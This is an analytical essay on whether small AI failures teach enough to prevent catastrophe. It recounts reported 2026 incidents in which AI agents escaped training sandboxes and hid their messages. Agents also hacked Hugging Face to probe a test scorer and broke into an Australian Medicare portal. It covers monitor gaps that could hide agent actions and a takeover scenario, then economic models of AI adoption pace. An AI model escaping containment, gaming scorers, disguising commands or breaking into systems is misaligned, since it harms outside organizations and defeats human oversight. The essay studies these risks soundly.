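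Christiano, Marks and others who expect to learn a lot from weaker systems should become more worried if safety methods stop working with each new generation. They should also worry if models behave worse when their inputs suggest that nobody is watching, if dangerous abilities appear without weaker forms coming first, or if AI monitors start to protect the systems they are supposed to watch. Any of these would suggest that experience with weaker systems is a poor guide to stronger ones.

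One commenter, drawing on research about forecasting, thought that people can usually learn something from similar cases, so anyone who says one future step will be unlike all the earlier ones has the burden of proof. The commenter would see it as important evidence if safety researchers at the leading AI companies said they learned a great deal from one model to the next. Their opinion would be useful, but Kokotajlo warns that companies are biased towards believing their own AIs are safe, so predictions that outsiders can check would be more convincing.

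A failed takeover attempt would be harder to interpret. People would have caught a dangerous AI and survived, as the optimists hope, but the AI would have been weak enough to catch. The attempt would support the optimists' case if researchers could explain why it happened, change how they trained the next, stronger model, and correctly predict what it would do with a similar opportunity.

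## Do small AI failures teach enough to prevent a large one?

Several AI failures in 2026 tested whether people learn from the failures they survive. Agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing broke into other organizations' computers without being asked to. The losses were small compared with those of a banking crisis, and everyone needed for an investigation was still there. People could therefore complete every step of the learning loop, and the dates show how quickly they did.

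| | Hugging Face attack | Medicare portal | Anthropic's break-ins | OpenAI's September escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | July 11–13, with early signs from May | June 19, Australian time | From April | September 20 |
| Detection | Hugging Face by July 16, OpenAI on July 19 | By August 12 | By July 30 | September 20 |
| Disclosure | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | September 10 to the agency, September 24 to the public | July 30 | By September 25 |
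| Explanation | August 26 | September 15, when the agency confirmed the weakness | July 30 | By October 23 |
| Change | Model shut down July 25, training pause announced August 18 | Portal offline September 15 | Halted tests and paused training, reported August 31 | Training paused until October 1 |
| Repeat | September 20, after the changes | None at Australian sites, OpenAI said in October | A fourth break-in, disclosed in September | None reported by October 23 |

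### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of something that looked minor. In May, some OpenAI agents in training started leaving notes for one another in an internal service meant only to supply them with software, although OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart. By late May, some had also used the service to reach the internet, and a team at the company had noticed both problems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

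On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff on call traced it to a test of the models' hacking skills and advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline on July 5, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on July 7. By July 8 agents had found a new way onto the internet and rebuilt their message board, and three days later they broke into Hugging Face.

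The repairs failed within about a day because they removed particular weaknesses but didn't change the agents' behaviour. The managers who handled the July outage didn't know how much the message board mattered, although colleagues had seen an agent using it six weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the episode as a series of missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

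Hugging Face caught the attack before OpenAI did. On July 16 it announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19. On July 20 OpenAI's investigators found login credentials that the company's agents had collected, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them after the attack.

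### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI let two investigators from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, spend six days at the company studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

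The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. METR found that they had already worked out how to produce the answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. The scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

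The right fix depends on why the agents attacked. A company that thought its agents wanted the answers might just hide the answers better, which would have left these agents with the same reason to attack.

OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to its own training. Agents sometimes earned rewards for cheating on training tasks, which made further cheating more likely. The hacking test also contained tasks that may have been impossible. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a task, the more likely they were to join in.

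The outside investigation had limits. It did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report discloses every removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this worry influenced some of their editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

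METR has since called for deeper investigations, which would also check whether a developer's planned changes address the root causes. Such investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI had locked away the family of models behind the attack by July 23, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main one. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for its latest models intended for release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

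OpenAI also changed its rules for responding to alarms. Automatic monitors now check the reasoning that its most capable models write out while using tools in training and tests. On June 27, the staff on call needed a reason to stop the test. Now, when staff receive one of the most severe alerts, they must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. This is weak evidence of how well they would detect a new kind of incident, because the company used this one to improve its monitoring.

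Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. That incident may have happened before the changes, so it may not be a true repeat.

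The September escape at OpenAI was clearly a small AI failure. A research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found several ways out, through unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings. OpenAI said none of these gave agents an easy way to reach the internet without its monitors noticing. It fixed the flaws, barred internet access for training and resumed training on October 1.

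OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is better than a quick repair, because testers caught the problem before any customer could use the model.

On October 22, after training had resumed, METR and Redwood reported several more weaknesses that they had found in a trial review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

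### A break-in that nobody noticed

On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when it was blocked from some information on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent got past the block and read non-public files. This could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

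No one in the Australian government noticed the break-in. OpenAI discovered it during the review it began after the Hugging Face attack, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* explains. Documents released to the Australian parliament show what followed, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates. OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12 but did not tell the agency that runs the portal until September 10, when it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email a day and a half later and took the portal offline on September 15. The prime minister's office heard on September 19. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard the same day, after a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had told it.

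OpenAI took up to 54 of the 83 days between the break-in and the email to find the incident, and at least another 29 to report it. The company said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The delay did little harm in this case, but if an agent had spent those 83 days corrupting records, some organizations might have had no backups left from before the corruption began.

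OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had learned to inform people sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the break-in might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The government is considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents, and OpenAI said it would welcome one.

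The Medicare break-in happened before the attack on Hugging Face, so it cannot show whether the later repairs worked. But it suggests that people were seeing only some of the failures. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Its review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day.

### How much did people learn?

There is a good case for optimism. The organizations all survived, and both companies gave up training time to make repairs. They changed their practices within weeks, while some banks kept the same business model from one crisis to the next. OpenAI also got faster at catching its own agents, which is the best sign that it learned something. It took up to 54 days to find the June break-in and eight days to notice the July attack, but it began its September pause on the day of the escape. Three cases are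 not much of a trend, though, and a simple escape during a training run may be easier to spot than a break-in at another company.

The record on prevention is less encouraging. New routes to the internet opened after the July repairs and again after the August changes, and OpenAI's own tests then found others. Detection can partly make up for this if the next escape is as small as September's, but it must also be fast enough to stop a more capable system before it does serious damage.

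Future failures may also be harder to see. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She calls the attack a major warning shot and fears it might be the last one this clear. She says the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people. They still disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. Agents that set out to deceive human investigators might leave much less evidence.

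Cotra thinks that within six months AI agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She can imagine such an operation recruiting later models, weakening the company's monitoring and eventually taking control. One reader objected that most ways of seizing power, such as a sudden coup by robots, would not be possible so soon. Another replied that Cotra's six-month estimate covered only the hidden operation, and that she expected a takeover to need many more steps.

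A third reader wondered whether "rogue" was the right word for systems that were trying very hard to complete a task. If that was all they were doing, developers might correct the behaviour by training agents to give up on impossible tasks, as OpenAI is now doing. That would be easier than changing an agent that wanted power for its own sake. But the distinction would not have helped Hugging Face, and an agent that tries too hard at a more dangerous task could do much more harm.

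### Does fixing one fault leave the others?

Learning from small failures works badly if the large ones have different causes. Suppose a fire insurer faces three kinds of fire, each with its own cause:

| Kind of fire | How often | Cost of each | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Once a year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Large | Once in 10 years | $10 million | $1 million |
| Enormous | Once in 100 years | $1 billion | $10 million |

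If the insurer studies every fire and prevents that kind from happening again, it will soon eliminate the small fires, and after a decade or two the large ones. It will then have prevented 99% of all fires but only 17% of its average losses. Its record will look excellent until the enormous fire comes. With so few fires, the insurer may also grow complacent, although it could not have learned much about the enormous fire from small ones with unrelated causes.

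Even when faults are of similar size, there can be too many to fix one at a time. A system with 100 parts contains about 1.2 billion different groups of six. If a serious fault can arise from an unlucky interaction within any of these groups, engineers who wait for each fault to appear will fix only a tiny fraction of them. The events of 2026 partly fit this pattern, because OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and agents found others.

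But some possible faults are more likely than others, and many can share a cause. OpenAI's first repairs closed particular routes to the internet, and its later changes were broader. Blocking internet access altogether can protect against undiscovered routes, as long as the block holds. Training agents to stop when a task is impossible could remove their reason to look for a route.

Large software companies release complicated programs full of bugs, fix the bugs as users find them, and still make products that billions of people rely on. This works because most of those bugs do little damage. Fixing bugs as they appear is much less safe when a single bug can ruin a company. In August 2012, a faulty software update at Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, sent out a huge number of mistaken orders. The firm lost about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes. Investors rescued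 it within days, and a rival took it over the following year. Other trading firms could learn from Knight's mistake because they had not shared its losses.

The fire example also depends on how large the worst loss can be. An insurer can never owe more than the total of its policies, and if that total is modest, preventing the common fires will remove most of the danger. For AI, the worst loss may be extinction. Some people doubt that an AI could cause extinction through a random blunder. They expect it would need to pursue a harmful aim competently in unfamiliar situations, and an AI able to do that would also make fewer careless mistakes. The danger would then come less from thousands of rare faults than from a single bad aim, which researchers might find and correct. But an AI could be very capable in new situations and still misjudge what people would want there, and those misjudgements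 could form their own long tail of rare faults.

Part of this disagreement can be tested with data. In 1953 the mathematician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees belongs to a new species. It is roughly the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals seen. If investigators sorted 100 AI failures by cause and found 30 causes that had each appeared only once, there would be about a 30% chance that the next failure had a new cause, provided conditions stayed the same. If this chance fell from one generation of models to the next, small failures would be revealing more of what can go wrong. OpenAI's review could supply these counts if the company published its incidents by cause. The method doesn't estimate how bad the next new failure will be.

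### Could safety work make the eventual failure worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb to a height from which the fall could kill her, so it would be better to refuse. The three philosophers build a similar argument about AI:

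1. A safety failure will happen.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that people should expect AI to have reached when it first fails.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people should not try to make AI safer. The philosophers offer this as a puzzle, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong. The argument does not apply to most safety measures. Sterilizing scalpels, for example, does not make them more dangerous over time.

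Suppose, with invented numbers, that the damage an AI failure would do starts at 1 unit and doubles every year. If safety measures delay the failure from year three to year six, the damage rises from 8 units to 64.

An optimist can reject the first premise, because safety measures might prevent the failure altogether. In this example, they would have to succeed more than seven times out of eight to bring the expected damage below 8. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become reliable enough, because it depends on fallible people and devices and each improvement is harder than the last, whereas doing damage requires no precision. The decision not to stop OpenAI's test on June 27 is an example of this human fallibility. Cappelen and colleagues add that if AI's power to protect and its power to harm grow together, a brief lapse in protection will do more damage the later it comes.

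People could also reduce the damage when a failure happens, as a net under a climber does. The philosophers think this gets harder as AI becomes more powerful, and that some losses, such as deaths, can't be repaired. But they allow that some measures both prevent failures and limit their damage, just as handles fixed to the rock would make a fall less likely and give a falling climber something to grab. OpenAI's 30-minute rule resembles these measures, because it could stop an escape early and limit the damage from one already under way.

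Another reply is that people learn from the first failure, so its severity isn't the only thing that matters. The philosophers answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. This overlooks how learning from one climb changes the next. Their own argument also depends on something like learning. Suppose that AI without safety measures fails after three years, and people rebuild it and carry on as before. It then fails again after six years, and the total damage is 72, compared with 64 if they had used safety measures from the start. The early failure adds 8 to the damage, and it reduces the total only if it makes people stop or teaches them to avoid the later failure. In this example, it would be worth having if it gave them more than a one in eight chance of preventing the later failure.

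The chance to learn from a failure is not a good reason to let it happen, since people may be able to learn the same lesson with less harm. Cappelen and colleagues define an AI failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The incidents of 2026 did not meet that definition. A company that studies such smaller incidents can learn about its systems without sacrificing anyone, though it may then use what it has learned to build more powerful systems that could do greater harm.

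Whether safety work helps a company build more powerful AI also depends on what the company would do without it. OpenAI's repairs in September allowed it to resume training. If OpenAI would otherwise have stayed paused, the repairs helped it build more powerful AI. If competition would have pushed it to resume anyway, the repairs made its training safer without making its models more powerful. The philosophers also worry that AI that seems safe will attract more investment and become dangerous sooner.

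A pause gives people time to investigate what went wrong before the next failure becomes more dangerous. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, but METR expects that fully investigating a single incident could take months.

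## How fast should AI advance if its failures cannot be undone?

A pause in AI development is worthwhile only if people use the time to learn or build something useful. Economists who model the right pace for a risky technology therefore reach different answers depending on how they think society learns. Going slowly makes sense if dangers come to light with time, but if only real use exposes them, going slowly also delays their discovery. If real use would reveal a danger only by causing a catastrophe, people have to learn about it some other way.

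### When time reveals the danger

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen. Society learns more over time, but the number of sectors that have switched doesn't affect how fast it learns.

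In this model, each year without a disaster makes it more likely that the technology is safe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and that, if it is, the disaster would occur at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming has fallen to about 8%, and after twenty years to about 3%. It is therefore best for sectors to adopt the technology gradually, beginning with those where it could do least harm. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe.

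An earlier draft, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), gives a rule for each sector. It should switch when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss,

where μ is the current chance that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then strike, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The loss is what being stuck would cost over all future years.

Suppose a sector produces 1 a year with the old technology and 1.5 with the new one, but the new one would do damage of 3 a year after a disaster. People discount the future at 5% a year. The old technology improves by 1% a year and the new one by 3%, and the damage also grows by 3%. A sector stuck with the new technology after a disaster would then lose 100, made up of 25 in output from the old technology (1/0.04) and 75 in damage beyond what the new one produces (1.5/0.02). If λ is 10% and η is 50%, the sector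 should switch to the new technology once μ falls below 10%.

If the new technology improved by 4% a year instead, the loss would be 175 and μ would have to fall below about 6%. Faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The published article limits this result to cases where the damage is large. But faster progress also widens the gap between the new technology and the old one, which can speed up adoption for a while.

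Acemoglu and Lensman say they assume, mostly for simplicity, that learning about a technology's dangers doesn't depend on its use. The assumption suits dangers researchers can study in a laboratory better than harms that arise only when millions of people change their behaviour.

### When only use reveals the danger

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, considers the case in which people can discover AI's harms only by using it. Laboratory research might show that a chatbot makes it easier to cheat on essays, for example, but not how students and teachers would adapt over several years. If harms can be discovered only through use, people would learn nothing by waiting to adopt AI. According to *Economic Policy*'s own summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, this reverses the precautionary argument.

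The model has two periods. Full adoption of AI brings a benefit of b = 1 in each period, but with probability μ AI is harmful and also does damage of d = 4. Results in the second period are weighted by δ = 0.9. If people adopt AI on a scale x between 0 and 1 and it is harmful, they discover this after the first period with probability x, so full adoption is certain to expose the harm. If people could never learn whether AI is harmful, they should adopt it only if the benefit exceeded the expected damage, that is, if μ were below 25%.

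Now suppose people can learn and can also stop using AI. Full adoption brings b − μd on average in the first period. In the second, people keep using AI only if it has proved harmless, so the total is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b.

This is positive if

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb) = 1.9 / 4.9, or about 39%.

At a 35% chance of harm, for example, people expect to lose 0.4 in the first period but gain 0.585 in the second. They accept the early loss to find out whether the technology is harmful. The earlier manuscript, Gans (2024), has a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the limit to 61%. But deriving the limit from the manuscript's own expression for the total gives a plus sign, and that total is already −0.55 at a 50% chance of harm, which is below the 61% limit.

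If people can't undo adoption, a harmful AI goes on doing damage in the second period on at least the scale they chose in the first. Consider reducing adoption slightly from the full level. For each unit of reduction, people give up b − μd now. But if AI proves harmful, they are stuck with one unit less of it, which saves d − b in the second period. Full adoption is therefore best only if

b − μd ≥ δμ(d − b),

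which means

μ ≤ b / ((1 + δ)d − δb) = 1 / 6.7, or about 15%.

Above that level, partial adoption is better. The best scale is

x = 1/2 + (b − μd) / (2δμ(d − b)).

This formula follows from the model's payoffs, but the manuscript gives a different one. Partial adoption is better than no adoption when the probability of harm is below about 29%.

| Chance that AI is harmful | If nobody can learn | If people can learn and reverse adoption | If people can learn but not reverse adoption |
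|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full adoption | Full adoption | Full adoption |
| 20% | Full adoption | Full adoption | 69% |
| 28% | None | Full adoption | 42% |
| 35% | None | Full adoption | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

When adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning more about AI's safety makes optimists more cautious and pessimists less so. At a 20% chance of harm, people should adopt slightly less AI so that less is at stake if it proves harmful. At 28%, they should adopt a moderate amount even at a loss, because they may discover that the rest is safe.

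Gans also examines what he calls lab learning, which is close to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption. Lab learning gives people no reason to change how much AI they use in the first period if they can reverse adoption, but it gives optimists a reason to wait if they can't. The disagreement over pace is therefore largely about where the evidence will come from, which may differ from one harm to the next.

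In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) prefers more small-scale experiments to a pause because AI's effects may be hard to reverse. He also wants governments to keep a variety of AI designs in development so that people can switch if the dominant one proves harmful. He is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, and he doesn't recommend full speed in every case.

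### When the first sign of harm is ruin

Gans's argument for speed relies on someone being able to respond after a harm appears. His paper doesn't consider a harm that ends everything when it first appears, but the model is easy to extend to cover one.

Suppose that a harmful AI does its usual damage in the first period and then destroys a future worth L. Full adoption is better than none only if the odds of harm satisfy

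μ / (1 − μ) < (1 + δ)b / (d − b + δL).

If L is zero, the limit is the same 39% as before. If the future is worth 100 times the benefit of AI in one period, the limit falls to 2%, and if it is worth 1,000 times that benefit, the limit falls to 0.2%. These limits treat ruin as a finite loss, unlike Kelly's betting formula.

Starting small postpones the risk of ruin from AI but doesn't by itself reduce it. Suppose there is a 2% chance that AI is ruinous, and people first adopt it at half the full scale, so they face a 1% chance of ruin in the first period. If they survive, they will be a little more confident that AI is safe, but going on to full adoption adds another risk of about 1%, so the total is still 2%. The total falls only if, in the meantime, people build defences or learn something beyond the fact that they survived.

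Good news doesn't support the argument either, because survivors who find out that they were right to adopt AI would have continued with it anyway. In Gans's model, an experiment is valuable because it can make people stop.

A higher chance of harm is acceptable if harmful AI usually gives a warning that people can survive, but only if they stop when they see it. Suppose it gives such a warning nine times out of ten, and people always stop. If the future is worth 100, the highest acceptable chance of harm rises from 2% to about 14%. People who expect many warnings can therefore reasonably favour a faster pace than people who expect none, even if they agree on how bad ruin would be.

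### Trials before release

Gans's planner decides how much AI everyone uses, but in practice a developer makes most of the decisions and may think the risk is small. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study this disagreement about risk in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They quote Sam Altman, who told an interviewer that the only way to address AI's risks appropriately is to "ship product and learn".

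In their model, a developer can first release AI to a limited group. The chance that the trial produces useful information is

(number of users / κ)^α,

where κ is the number of users needed for certainty, and α is below 1. Suppose κ is a million and α is 1/2. A trial with 10,000 users has a 10% chance of being informative, and one with 250,000 users has a 50% chance. The first users teach the most, so a small trial can be worthwhile even when full release is too risky.

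Taxing developers for the harm they cause works if everyone agrees about the risk. But suppose a product would earn its developer $10 million, and the regulator expects it to do $30 million of harm. If the developer expects only $5 million of harm, it will release the product, expecting a small tax bill. The regulator could instead charge for expected harm in advance, but the right charge depends on what the developer believes, so a developer that wanted a lower charge would pretend to be more worried than it was.

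Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that regulators should control quantities. If the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator limits the first release to a trial, then uses the results to approve wider use or order the product's withdrawal. As a real example, they cite Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict access to its Claude Mythos model while the company learned about the risks.

Their model represents a release that nobody can reverse by giving the second period no weight, which rules out trials and leaves the regulator only able to permit the product or forbid it. Gans's model is less strict, because people who stay out of an irreversible trial can still benefit from its results. Which approach fits better depends on whether the harm stays within the trial. A chatbot that gives 10,000 people bad medical advice mostly harms those people, but a system that copies itself onto other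 computers may affect everyone, however few people were in the trial.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

People can learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting. A drug's side effects, for instance, may appear only after many patients have taken it and several years have passed. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning for a firm that can increase the scale of a technology but never reduce it. The firm is more eager to take risks than society, because it gains more if the technology succeeds or suffers less if it does harm. It also knows at least as much as the regulator.

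They recommend an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator sets a maximum scale based on what she has learned so far, and the firm can choose any scale up to that limit. In an invented example, she might allow a scale of 3 this year, then raise the limit to 5 next year if the evidence is reassuring or keep it at 3 if it is not.

Their first theorem is that the right adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever else the firm might know and however eager it might be. The regulator sets the limit at the path she would choose if she ran the technology herself. If the firm has no extra information and goes as fast as the limit allows, society does as well as it would under her direct control. If the firm goes slower, it must see a reason for caution, and because the firm is more eager than society, that reason should matter at least as much to society.

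The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to her rule. If the technology can have only a finite number of scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that offers the best guarantee and that she would never have reason to abandon. She could never later find a replacement that did at least as well in every possible case and better in some, so she doesn't need to commit to the rule in advance.

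These results are strong, but the best available guarantee may still be poor. A regulator who knows little may set the limit far too high or too low. The theorems don't determine what the limit for AI should be, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set it and how to enforce it. They also think, with hindsight, that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments was premature, because people have since learned a great deal from more powerful systems without significant harm.

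An adaptive limit works less well if the first bad news is an irreversible catastrophe, because by then it is too late to lower the limit or stop raising it. The regulator would have to rely on what people learn from waiting and from smaller failures. Waiting may also give people time to make a dangerous technology safer, for example through safety research, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold in that case.

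### Does safety knowledge carry over to stronger AI?

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models a catastrophe that nobody can learn from. (Li Gan and Joshua Gans are different economists.) In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, research to make AI more capable and research to make it safer. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the risk of catastrophe at any moment, multiplying it by e^(−S).

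Some of this knowledge may stop working as AI becomes more capable. After a gain in capability of ΔF, the share that remains useful is

exp(−dΔF),

where d is now the rate at which knowledge loses its value. Gan measures capability from 0, for an AI that can fully automate software engineering, to 1, for one that beats top experts at nearly all mental work. If d is 0.69, about 71% of the knowledge survives half the climb and 50% survives all of it.

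Halving the stock of knowledge cuts the protection by much more than half. A stock of 3 makes catastrophe about 20 times less likely at any moment, but a stock of 1.5 makes it only about 4.5 times less likely. The case for preparing early therefore depends heavily on how much knowledge transfers from weaker AI to stronger AI.

A month spent on safety research makes every later model safer, but it also means another month of running the current one. The pause reduces the overall risk if

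knowledge gained in the month × danger still ahead > danger of standing still for a month.

This usually favours pausing early, while the current model is fairly safe and most of the danger lies ahead. Pausing later can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and findings from an early pause would lose their value.

Gan tests the timing in a scenario where the whole rise in AI capability takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Both numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. AI researchers surveyed typically estimate the chance of catastrophe at 5% to 10%, so the results are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting the risk. The table shows the effect of a 12-month pause in which the company shifts its capability research to safety.

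| Productivity of safety research at the end of the climb | Knowledge that survives the climb | Best time to start the pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | 100% | At once | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | 100% | At once | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | 50% | Month 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | 50% | Month 9 | 30% | 27% |

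Learning first is best, or nearly so, in three of the four cases. Poor transfer roughly doubles the remaining risk, while choosing the best time to start lowers it by three percentage points at most. Starting a pause too late can be worse than not pausing at all. For a pause with only the usual amount of safety research, this happens after about month 16, when the current model is already very dangerous and capability has little further to rise.

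Gan also asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year. The ceiling in the scenario is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. No policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. Under one plan, a company spends a year on safety, then repeats its original development path while putting all its spare computing power into more safety research. This plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. In the worst case the plan allows for, the risk of catastrophe is 8%. If half the safety knowledge fades while the company repeats its development path, the plan fails even when research is as productive as assumed.

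Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it achieved nothing, slowing down could increase the risk, because people would spend longer with each dangerous model. Under that assumption, a rule limiting capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points in one version of the scenario.

The formula for transfer also assumes that knowledge fades smoothly. Yudkowsky fears an abrupt failure, in which safety methods seem to work until an AI can tell that it is strong enough to win. Researchers could estimate d by checking how well each method still works on the next generation of models, but a steady rate of loss across several generations would not rule out a sudden loss later.

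### What does waiting cost?

A policy that makes AI safer by delaying it also delays its benefits. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones models this trade-off by assuming that AI speeds up economic growth but has a small chance of causing human extinction. Summarizing an earlier version, Acemoglu and Lensman write that whether people should use AI depends crucially on how averse they are to risk and on whether there is a limit to how much extra consumption can improve their lives.

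The extinction risk people should accept in exchange for AI's benefits depends on how much extra income improves their lives, as an invented example shows. Suppose a year of life today is worth 5, extinction is worth 0, and AI would make everyone ten times richer. If each doubling of income improves life by the same amount, a year of life with AI would be worth 5 + ln 10, or about 7.3, and people should accept up to a 32% chance of extinction to get it. If instead the value of a year can never exceed 6, and is 6 − 1/10, or 5.9, at ten times today's income, the highest acceptable risk is 15%. Making people a hundred times richer would raise the acceptable risk to 48% in the first case but only to about 17% in the second.

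This compares having AI with never having it, whereas a pause only postpones it. Suppose each doubling of income is equally valuable, which is the assumption more favorable to AI, and people discount the future by 2% a year. If launching AI now carries a 10% risk of extinction, waiting a year is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk to below about 9.6%. The required reduction is small, but a delay that leaves the risk unchanged is not worthwhile.

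If AI were delayed by a year, someone with five years to live would lose a fifth of their time with it. About 60 million people die every year, and some of them would live longer if AI soon brought better medicine. People who care mainly about those alive today will therefore accept less delay than people who give equal weight to future generations. This disagreement is about values, so measuring AI risk cannot settle it.

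Gan measures the harm of delay by the value of the services customers lose. The plan that works even with the least productive safety research loses all of that value in the first two years and 13% over five years. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, another plan loses about half over two years and only 4.1% over five. Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would therefore reduce customers' losses even if it changed no one's opinion of the danger.

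Delay may also let a less careful rival take the lead. Gan's one-year deadline is based on an estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. But the model doesn't include the rival, so it can't show how the rival would respond to a pause.

### Can a safety case replace learning from failure?

If a failure would be too harmful to learn from, people can demand a good argument beforehand that it won't happen. Regulators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms often require a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough for a stated purpose. A government could require one before an AI company starts a large training run, and block the run if independent assessors find the argument unconvincing.

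Gan's scenario includes a rough estimate from the AI Futures Project that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan uses this estimate to set the productivity of safety research in the model, so the model's results can't confirm it.

A safety case can give people something to learn from before any harm occurs. Suppose it requires a company to predict what its next model will be able to do, how often the model will try to get around its restrictions and which monitors will detect these attempts, and then to check the predictions at several points during training. If the model turns out to be much more capable than predicted, the company learns that it doesn't understand the model while the model is still contained and training can be stopped, rather than after an escape.

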